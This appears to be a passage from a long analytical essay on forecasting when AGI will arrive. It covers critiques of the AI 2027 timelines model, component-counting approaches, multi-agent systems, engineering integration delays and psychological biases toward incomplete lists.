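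Titotal noticed the problem by running the formula backwards in time. It implied that AI progress in 2022 was about 0.6 times the normal pace, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. But Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster.

Fixing the bug moved the simpler model's median about nine months later. If the fix had the same effect on the gaps model, Lifland's median there would move from March 2030 to about December 2030. According to the forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, all the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

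### What the critics objected to

Titotal's best-known objection is to the assumption that time horizons may grow faster than exponentially, which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In that case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, even if it started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

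The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. They also defended the infinite horizon, since METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, and an AI that beats people at tasks of every length therefore has no upper limit on its horizon. They now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

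Their defence is reasonable for the distant future, but it doesn't show that the shortening starts now or that 10% is the right figure. The objection matters much less for the gaps model because the first gap is only five doublings long. Making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before reduces that gap from 15 months to about 12.

Another objection applies to both models. Titotal drew six curves, each defensible given METR's data if the forecaster could justify ignoring some of the points. Five of them predicted a superhuman coder in anywhere from less than a year to about ten years, and the sixth never reached one. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique, and also agreed that a graph they had circulated to illustrate the forecast didn't represent the model's typical output.

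A commenter complained that the model had so many adjustable numbers that the forecasters could have tuned it to match what they already believed. Lifland said he had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters is a reason for distrust. The order of events supports the complaint, because the team first set the story in 2027 before the detailed version of the model existed. They chose that year because of one member's median, which drew on general arguments and a crude early version of the gaps model.

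The forecasters defend their model by saying that people can't avoid acting on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, acts on such a view whether or not they write down a number. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they argue that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. That is a fair reason to build and publish a model, and titotal could find the bug only because the forecasters had published their code. But it is a weaker reason to trust the date, since one line of code changed it by nine months.

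### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with a new one that has no list of gaps, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Like the simpler of the old models, it extrapolates METR's time horizon, but it does so to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress an "automated coder" will require. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, which is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder. Later stages of the model cover AI that chooses experiments as well as the best researchers, and then AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much closer to AGI.

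For a superhuman coder, the new model with Lifland's median settings gives December 2031. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 on its faster-than-exponential setting. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the coder exists | About 2 years later |
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | About 1 year later |
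| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power, which limits how much extra labour helps | About 1 year later |

The team says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI. The shift is smaller than five years when measured from the gaps model, because Lifland's forecast had already reached March 2030 in May, 21 months before December 2031.

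The new model still has to account for the gaps, but it combines them into one number. A forecaster has to decide what time horizon on METR's tidy tasks would correspond to an automated coder at a real company, allowing for large codebases, vague instructions and everything else in the table. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. In May, Lifland had preferred the gaps model because it didn't hide the gaps in one required horizon. The new model estimates the speed-up from AI much more carefully, but readers can no longer see which missing ability accounts for the wait.

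The team acknowledged this weakness in 2026. Its update for the second quarter added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

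The starting point is uncertain. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4, while a METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With the same doubling time, the wait is 13 months if the starting uplift is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

The same update found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that his estimates from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. But he chose all the thresholds himself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The team also now bases its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

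### Was RE-Bench saturated on time?

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported that by May 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had beaten the median human expert on five of the RE-Bench tasks, given 32 hours in total. The best published score at the end of the year was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares this with the median prediction of 1.1 in a survey of 421 forecasters. Two members of the AI 2027 team, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, were less accurate than that median. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, RE-Bench was their worst question because they expected faster progress.

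The score of 1.13 isn't quite comparable with the forecast's bar of 1.5, because the two sets of five tasks have only three in common. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access, as it explains in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), while Lifland and Jurkovic had left out a different two. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Google's previous models on most tasks. It improved sharply on two, including one that Lifland and Jurkovic had excluded because a model could succeed by luck.

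In 2026 AI systems came close to a perfect result on RE-Bench, but by an easier standard than the forecast's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's records, lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 62% for Opus 4.5. METR counts a run as a success if it reaches the average score of its human testers after eight hours. A model could pass every task that way and still average far less than 1.5, so it is uncertain whether any system saturated RE-Bench in 2026 as the forecast defined it.

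The time horizon is another way to check. The forecast assumed that a system that saturates RE-Bench can do tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours in May 2026. This suggests that AI had reached the starting point for the gaps by then, about half a year before Lifland's median. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's progress, because the forecast measured tasks by how long they take top experts, and METR's testers are less expert.

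The gaps model can then be rerun roughly from May 2026. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, going from 3.1 hours to 89 takes about 17 months, so the first gap closes around October 2027. The forecasters estimated how many months the other six gaps would take at the pace of 2024, so a rough adjustment is to divide those months by 1.9, METR's figure for the speed-up at Anthropic. That gives a superhuman coder in July 2028 with Jurkovic's estimates, November 2028 with Lifland's and July 2030 with FutureSearch's. These dates are somewhat too early because they come from adding medians, but they would be too late if AI's help with research keeps growing. The two-year spread comes entirely from the estimates for these six gaps, most of which the forecasters based largely on judgement.

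## Do finished components add up to a general system?

AI 2027 defined each milestone to include all the earlier ones, so a system that reached the last milestone would already have parts that worked together. Most component counts have no such rule. For the invented research assistant, early 2034 is only the date by which all three components exist somewhere. A laboratory could then have one model that reads diagrams, another that runs projects and a third that learns on the job, but no assistant that does all three.

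Whether components finished in separate models count depends on the forecast's target. Khoja and Hiscott's target is a single released model, so three separate ones wouldn't count. The expert panel's target was a commercial system, which could contain any number of models. A system whose general ability comes from several specialised parts working together could therefore meet it.

### Services and patchworks

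In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes general AI as a growing collection of services that each do one kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. He compares it to a company, which can do things that none of its employees could do alone. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because neither subject depends much on the other. The manager of a chemical business needs only a little of what each specialist knows, so the specialists can work together without sharing most of their knowledge. Drexler expects AI services to work together in the same way, with some coordinating the rest.

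Drexler imagines routing work with a map on which similar tasks are close together and each service covers an area. The map needs many dimensions because tasks differ in many ways, such as subject, required speed and type of output. A trained network converts each request into a position on the map, and the system sends the request to the nearest service. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used this kind of matching to recommend products, with billions of customers and items.

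A new task may be one that no existing component can handle. For such tasks, Drexler proposes services that build other services. Some would train a new network on demand. If that failed, slower and more expensive services would do AI research, such as searching for new network designs and training methods. This approach could also make up for the lack of continual learning. A central developer could collect the experience of every copy of a service and train a better version, so no service would have to learn while in use. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can do this with millions of miles of driving a day.

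This argument depends mostly on the services that do AI research. A system that can automate all AI research can fill any gap, but a forecaster still has to predict when such a system will exist, and automating AI research is one of the hardest components on any list. Drexler also expected more specialisation than has happened so far. He found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge, but a single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry. If general AI needs fewer components than he thought, there are also fewer connections between them that could fail.

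*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to AI agents. It describes "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that has general ability even though no single member does. In one example, the group produces a financial report. One agent takes the job and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

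In a patchwork, agents pass each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If none is good enough, they break the task into smaller ones, restate it or work on it together. They share information through common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find and use one another's skills. They might also buy skills from each other in a market with nobody in charge.

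Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to survive because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The timing would then depend partly on how cheaply businesses can put agents to work. It could also depend on coordination, since a better method of assigning tasks might suddenly make a group of existing agents far more capable. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) describes such a change in a theoretical model where the operator improves only the routing and communication. Tests of individual agents would miss such a change, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a group routinely completes but no member can do alone.

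If they are right, a forecast that requires one model to have every component could be too late. But routing work between agents only helps if some agent has the needed ability. If no agent gets better at a job by doing it, for example, routing won't fix that unless one of them can build the missing ability. Tomašev and colleagues also allow people to do narrow tasks within the patchwork, and they count the result as AGI in a weaker sense. A forecaster should exclude such cases, because a person can hide a missing component by doing the work it would do.

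### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a composite system does a job in ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a failure at any step ruins the job. If the failures are unrelated, the system finishes the job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With a hundred steps, it finishes about 0.6% of the time. To finish ten-step jobs 80% of the time, the system needs 97.8% reliability at each step, and for hundred-step jobs it needs 99.8%.

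Checking each step makes the whole task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work, and the system can retry each step once. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%, and all ten succeed 89% of the time.

| Ten steps, each 95% reliable | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| No checking | 60% |
| Checker catches half of failures, one retry | 77% |
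| Checker catches 80%, one retry | 89% |
| Checker catches 80%, unlimited retries | 90% |
| Checker catches every failure, one retry | 98% |
| Same checker, unlimited retries, but 3 of the 5 failures in every 100 are on work the system can never do | 74% |

A better checker helps much more than extra retries, because the system doesn't retry when a mistake goes unnoticed. Mistakes are easier to catch in software, where tests find many of them automatically, than in a literature review, which has no such tests.

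The last row matters most for component counts, because retrying corrects slips but can't supply a missing ability. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that many failures come from missing abilities, since the model failed every time at some tasks and succeeded every time at others of similar length. If GPT-6 Astra's errors came at a steady rate, its 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks would imply an 80% success rate on tasks of almost four hours. The reported task length for 80% success was only 70 minutes, which also suggests that Astra finds some fairly short tasks much harder than others.

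One weak component can also hold back the rest. If a job requires ten steps to succeed, and nine are 99% reliable while the tenth is 50% reliable, the job succeeds 46% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect raises this only to 50%, while raising the weak step to 99% raises it to 90%. Fourati's coherence-based measure heavily penalizes a system with no ability in one domain for a similar reason. A job that needs every step to succeed is the worst case, though, and a weak component matters less in tasks that don't depend on it. A system that can't follow a film may still prepare tax returns well.

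### Are several agents better than one?

Agents in a team can check each other's work. But a team also calls the model many more times, and many published comparisons set it against a single model that answers only once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that could answer several times or use a similar budget. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model had several tries.

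One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. Five agents that debated for two rounds reached 71.5%, which looks like a gain from teamwork only when compared with the single answer.

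Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can't add information when every agent reads the same question. It can only add thinking, which a single model can also do. Discussion can also lower accuracy, because agents can talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 20% chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, wherever it began, so a team that starts at 80% gets worse with every round.

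In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same thinking budget. Single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require several facts in sequence. Their theory predicts that teams will catch up when a single agent makes poor use of the text it is given. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that teams help when the work divides into parallel parts or involves more material than one agent can hold. Teams can do worse when each step depends on the last, because messages take effort and agents make coordination mistakes.

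These results are stronger evidence against debate among similar agents than against a patchwork, whose members have different skills and information. For example, three agents might each know one secret number, either 0 or 1, and have to decide whether the total is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly.

Agents may still fail to combine what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among agents running the same openly available model, the agents debated and scored worse than random guessing on four-choice questions. A stronger model might do much better. For the hypothetical research assistant, a team seems more useful for reading two hundred papers than for running a month of experiments, where each result determines what to try next.

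### Unproven parts in chemical plants and weapons

Engineers were combining new components into large systems long before AI, and the results are well documented. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, examined plants that make products such as chemicals and fuels. Each plant is a chain of linked steps, so one failed unit can stop the whole plant.

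Merrow and colleagues used confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants built in North America over about fifteen years, with production figures for 43. They measured each plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, which leaves out most of the early problems that all new plants have. Companies usually planned on 85 to 95% of design capacity, but the average plant achieved 72%. The nine plants that used only commercially proven steps averaged 94%, while those with at least one unproven step averaged 66%.

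They then looked for the combination of features that best explained the differences:

output (% of capacity) = 85.8 − 9.7 × *unproven steps* + 0.33 × *known flows* − 4.1 × *waste problems* − 17.9 (if the plant mainly handles solids)

"Known flows" is the percentage of the equations for heat and materials that engineers could base on data from earlier plants, and "waste problems" is a rating from 0 to 5. In the formula, each unproven step lowers output by nearly ten points. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation between plants, but it would probably fit other plants less well, because Merrow and colleagues used the same 43 plants to choose these four features from a longer list.

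Merrow and colleagues were somewhat surprised that new links between proven steps added nothing to the explanation. The total number of steps added nothing either. This supports Drexler's view, since it suggests that parts with a record of working can be combined in new ways without much trouble.

The difficulty of integration shows up in the known flows instead. Engineers use those equations to decide how large each piece of equipment must be. If the first step is new, they have to guess what it will deliver to every later step. By the formula, a plant with no flows known from experience produces 33 points less than one where all of them are known, a larger loss than three unproven steps would cause. A new learning component could cause similar trouble in an AI system, because every part that relies on what it has learned would receive untested inputs.

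The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found a similar pattern in weapons programmes. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assesses 62 programmes and counts a technology as mature once someone has shown it working in a realistic environment. Only 16% of programmes had all their critical technologies mature when development began.

| | Began with mature technologies | Began with immature technologies |
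|---|---|---|
| Growth in development cost, weighted by programme cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Growth in development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Average delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

The comparison is observational, and programmes that rely on immature technology are probably more ambitious in other ways too. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reports similar growth in development costs, 4.8% for programmes with mature technology and 34.9% for those without, but many of the same programmes appear in both reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) reports a statistical analysis of 17 programmes in which three practices were associated with significantly lower cost growth and shorter delays. One of the three was bringing critical technologies close to their final form before development.

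Delays also spread between linked programmes. The US Army's Future Combat Systems had 18 components and depended on two separate communications programmes, both of which had cost, schedule and performance problems. GAO warned in 2007 that if those two programmes weren't ready on time, the Army might have to buy costly substitutes, change its schedule or accept a less capable system.

People know about this problem, but it still happens. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, even though the process is supposed to take five years.

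A high benchmark score is weaker evidence than either RAND or GAO required. It shows that an ability works under test conditions, while RAND counted a step as proven only after commercial use. A forecaster should therefore treat a component that has just passed its benchmark as unproven. Adding GAO's 20 months would move the invented research assistant's date from early 2034 to late 2035. The real delay may be shorter, because software developers can test and replace parts much faster than weapons makers can, but a forecast that allows for no delay is hard to defend.

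### Driverless cars

A driverless car has to see the road, predict what others will do, plan a route through them and control the vehicle. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course by themselves in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Early versions of several of these parts therefore already worked together, though on a course with no ordinary traffic.

Confident predictions followed. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless ride service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

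By November 2026 Waymo operated in 13 areas and used freeways in five of them, according to company figures in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. A separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued on city streets. It was the second freeway pause of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Corrections that Waymo made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

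Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company's own safety analyses. A system can therefore do better than people on average and still fail in an uncommon situation badly enough to lose access to a whole class of road.

The public accounts don't identify which part failed. The cars may not have detected the closure, or they may have detected it and planned the wrong response. The situation may also have been one that the engineers hadn't thought to list. A forecaster who marked driving as finished when the Phoenix service opened would have been right about those streets. But six years later, Waymo had introduced freeway rides in only some of its service areas and had just suspended all of them.

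## How much does the list leave out?

When GPT-4 was the leading model, a commenter in an online discussion defended a forecast that AGI was less than ten years away. The commenter imagined a technology that needs ten components, nine of which engineers have worked out how to build over several decades, and asked whether it is still far off because nobody has made any progress on the tenth. The commenter thought AGI's missing component was fluid intelligence, or on-the-spot reasoning, and that a breakthrough about as large as the transformer would supply it.

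The other person in the discussion asked whether the tenth component was supposed to be about as hard as the first nine, and whether the pace had slowed. The last component might also turn out to be many components. Finishing nine brings the technology closer but gives little reason to think it is close. The first person admitted that the example was underspecified and appealed instead to the common-sense impression that GPT-4 was close to general AI. The other person shared that impression, but suspected that it arose because GPT-4 already had some fluid intelligence. If GPT-4 had none, the impression would be weak evidence that general AI was close.

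The example is more ambiguous than either of them noticed, because the answer depends on how the work was organised. Suppose the first nine components took 45 years. If engineers built them one after another, each took five years on average, and the tenth should take about five more. But if teams worked on all ten from the start, the tenth is still unfinished after 45 years of work. If waiting times are exponential, finishing nine components in 45 years implies an average of about 23 years per component, so the last would take another 23 years on average. And if the tenth component is really four, each as hard as one of the first nine, even the five-year estimate becomes 20 years.

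Judging by the tests in the AGI score, AI now has most of fluid intelligence, the supposed last component. This took three and a half years, which supports the optimist's view. But AI still lacks continual learning, so fluid intelligence wasn't the last component.

### Why bridges stand up

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticises a more general form of the optimist's reasoning in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. People often tell him that researchers have removed certain obstacles that used to separate existing systems from AGI, and that AGI could therefore arrive at any time. He answers that this is like expecting a bridge to hold weight just because nobody can see anything stopping it, when somebody has to know how to build one.

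He allows that some things work without much understanding. Breeders improve animals while knowing little about what happens inside them, and an engineer who has designed many similar devices can assume that the next one will work unless something is clearly wrong with it. But the breeder starts with genes that evolution has already refined, and the engineer starts with earlier designs that worked. Nobody has built an AGI, so its developers have nothing comparable to start from.

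Another version of the argument is that so many people are trying to build AGI that one of them will succeed if it is feasible. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a reason to expect that somebody will eventually find the missing ideas. He objects when people use it to argue that no ideas are missing, because that treats discoveries that nobody has made yet as if they had been made.

He also objects to forecasts of the form "we just need X", where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning. Once a researcher publishes some version of X, people cross it off the list, though that version may be far weaker than the one they had in mind. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but the play children learn from is much richer than a match against a copy of oneself. A forecaster can therefore mark an item as finished when part of it is still missing. Continual learning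 is an obvious candidate for this mistake, since some lists already count a product that saves notes to a file as having memory.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim to know how many ideas are missing. He gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% over the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075, and he warns readers not to take these numbers seriously. For a proper model, he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for a fixed number of discoveries made one after another, and mixing several accounts for uncertainty about that number. Suppose each idea takes five years on average, and AGI is equally likely to need one, two, four or eight more. The chance of having them all within ten years is then 40%. About nine-tenths of that chance comes from the cases where only one or two ideas are missing,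 so expecting AGI early mostly means expecting the list to be nearly complete.

The bridge comparison is a good answer to the argument that no obstacle exists because none is known, but it gives little indication of how many obstacles there are. It also applies less well to trained networks than to bridges, because early language models learned to translate while learning to predict text, although nobody designed them to translate. Benson-Tilsen thinks such models mostly gain what is already in their data. If so, the components most likely to be missing from a list are those that people's writing doesn't record.

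### New gaps behind the old ones

A critic of AI 2027 made a similar objection to its list of seven gaps. The critic argued that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after the original ones close. The critic also noted that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Some important abilities, such as intuitive leaps and judgement that depends on context, may be impossible to benchmark, the critic added, and a list based on benchmarks would omit them.

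One of the forecast's authors replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the target than the ones AI 2027 used, though he agreed that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence and that this should serve as a warning. He didn't think a superhuman coder needed many new ideas, and he thought AI could already produce some. The reply works fairly well for a superhuman coder, because coding is a narrow target, companies watch their engineers do it every day, and the forecast had a row for other gaps. It would be a weak defence of a list for AGI, because people are the only finished example anyone can inspect.

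The forecast also depends on when somebody notices a missing component. In the invented forecast for a research assistant, an even chance that a fourth component as hard as continual learning was needed moved the median from early 2034 to mid-2035. That calculation assumed a team would start on the fourth component at the same time as the other three. If nobody notices it until the other three are finished, its whole development time is added to theirs, and the median moves to late 2037.

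Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject with Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI much sooner. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, which followed a live debate between the two, Demski relays an argument from an audience member, who compared their exchange to whack-a-mole. The audience member argued that Benson-Tilsen could keep naming shortcomings of language models and Demski could keep suggesting ways round them, but that at some point Demski should generalise and expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet.

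Demski gave two replies. First, the whack-a-mole comparison comes from AI safety, where the first problem that everyone misses could be fatal, but researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. Second, those researchers don't need to solve every problem themselves. If AI becomes good enough at research, it can take over the work.

The first reply shows why an unlisted gap needn't prevent AGI, but each retry takes time, so a gap can still delay AGI, which matters to a forecaster trying to predict a date. The second reply is stronger because the forecaster would need to list only what AI still lacks to do AI research. That list is shorter than the one for AGI, and AI companies have good reason to investigate what belongs on it, though it may still omit something.

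### The car that won't start

Psychologists have tested whether people notice when a list is incomplete. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of the six branches removed. Every participant estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they could see.

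Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have counted those failures under "all other problems". The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three psychologists, gives the results. The last column below adds up what people who saw the full diagram assigned to "other" and to the branches missing from the shorter one.

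| Who, and which branches were missing | People | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, none missing | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, none missing | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

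One group of students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It left out the battery, but they still assigned more than three-quarters of all failures to the three remaining branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Readers of a short list of missing AI components may likewise underestimate how much work is left.

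The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as everyone else, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, students moved about a sixth of the missing failures to "other", while mechanics moved about two-fifths. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

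The figures in the "should have been" column are other people's estimates, not records of real breakdowns. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, so showing a branch may inflate its share. The true shortfall could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, but it is unlikely to disappear. Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and concluded that people underestimate the "other" branch largely because causes missing from the diagram don't come to mind. Confusion about which branch a cause belongs to also contributes.

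The forecasters behind AI 2027 assigned between 9 and 20% of the total to their row for other gaps, about the same range as the people who saw shortened diagrams. Nobody knows the right figure, so this doesn't prove that the row was too small. But the mechanics' numbers illustrate how much such an error could matter. Suppose engineers must build the components one after another, and the listed ones take ten years. The whole job takes 12.7 years if unlisted components make up 21.5% of the total work, and 17.9 years if they make up 44.1%.

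A forecaster of AGI is also in a worse position than the students were. Everyone in the experiment had heard of a flat battery and could have remembered it with some effort, but a forecaster can't remember a component that nobody has thought of.

### Does a longer list give a better estimate?

If people overlook whatever isn't in front of them, listing more of the parts should help. In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who answered straight away. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer, as *Backward planning* describes, so a longer estimate is usually a better one. *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, which summarises later research, says more cautiously that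 breaking a task into parts can reduce the error "at times".

It depends on which parts people list. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry on a computer. They reminded one group of a quick part of the job, adding italics and bold type, and another group of a slow part, inserting phonetic symbols. A third group got no list. Students reminded of the quick part gave lower estimates than those with no list. Students reminded of the slow part gave the highest estimates, but the difference between them and the group with no list could have been due to chance.

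Hadjichristidis and colleagues then asked 101 students how long it would take to get ready for a date. Students reminded of an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, gave longer estimates than students reminded of a late one, putting on the outfit they had chosen. The researchers suggest that people picture the steps after the one mentioned in more detail than the steps before it, so thinking about the final step makes the rest feel finished. In another study, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

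If forecasting AGI is at all like estimating how long it takes to get dressed, a list of the usual missing abilities won't correct anyone's estimate, because people would have thought of memory and planning anyway. The useful abilities to list are those that take a long time to develop and that most people forget. For a research assistant, one might be learning which colleagues' results to trust. The person who pictured nine finished components and one to go was also looking at the task from its last step, the position from which the students gave their shortest estimates.

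Listing can even make people more optimistic. Across ten studies in *Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit* (Xiao, 2025), people planned to do more when they saw a task divided into subcategories than when they saw it whole. The same work seemed to take less effort when divided, but people didn't go on to do more of it. Xiao asked how much work people would take on, while Kruger and Evans asked how long a fixed job would take, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. But a forecaster can't assume that dividing AGI into ten components will make the predicted date more cautious.

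### Every task and every occupation

The survey dates for automating every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) are 69 years apart, which may be the largest difference of this kind in any AI forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw answers, before any curve fitting, are also far apart. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance of automation to reach 50%, the median answers were 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the medians were 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

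The survey put the two questions to different people. Those asked about all occupations first estimated dates for particular ones, such as surgeon and retail salesperson. Someone who has just thought about surgery knows that "every occupation" includes skilled manual work, while someone asked about "every task" may be thinking mainly about desk work. On this reading, the 69-year gap is partly time that respondents added for components they would otherwise have overlooked.

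Other readings are possible. Unlike the occupation question, the task question also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would make the task date earlier. Nothing in the survey shows that the later date is more accurate. Someone who has just imagined several difficult jobs may overestimate how many jobs are that difficult.

Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers with equal weight and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Of the seven articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks.

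### Counting what nobody has listed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they marked the first time. The same method can estimate how many items a list leaves out.

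Suppose two forecasters independently list the missing components of AGI. One names ten, the other names eight, and six appear on both lists. The second forecaster found six of the first one's ten, or 60%. If that forecaster also found 60% of all the missing components, then eight is 60% of the total, and the total is

10 × 8 ÷ 6 = 13.3

The two lists together contain twelve different components (10 + 8 − 6), so about one more is missing from both.

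The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the same component, for example, on whether "hierarchical planning" on one list matches "executive functions" on the other. If a stricter reader finds fewer matches, the estimate rises quickly.

| Components on both lists | Different components listed | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
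| 6 | 12 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 | 6 |

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent and every component is equally easy to find, but neither is true of AGI. Forecasters read the same papers and see the same model failures, so they tend to list the same obvious gaps. This overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are.

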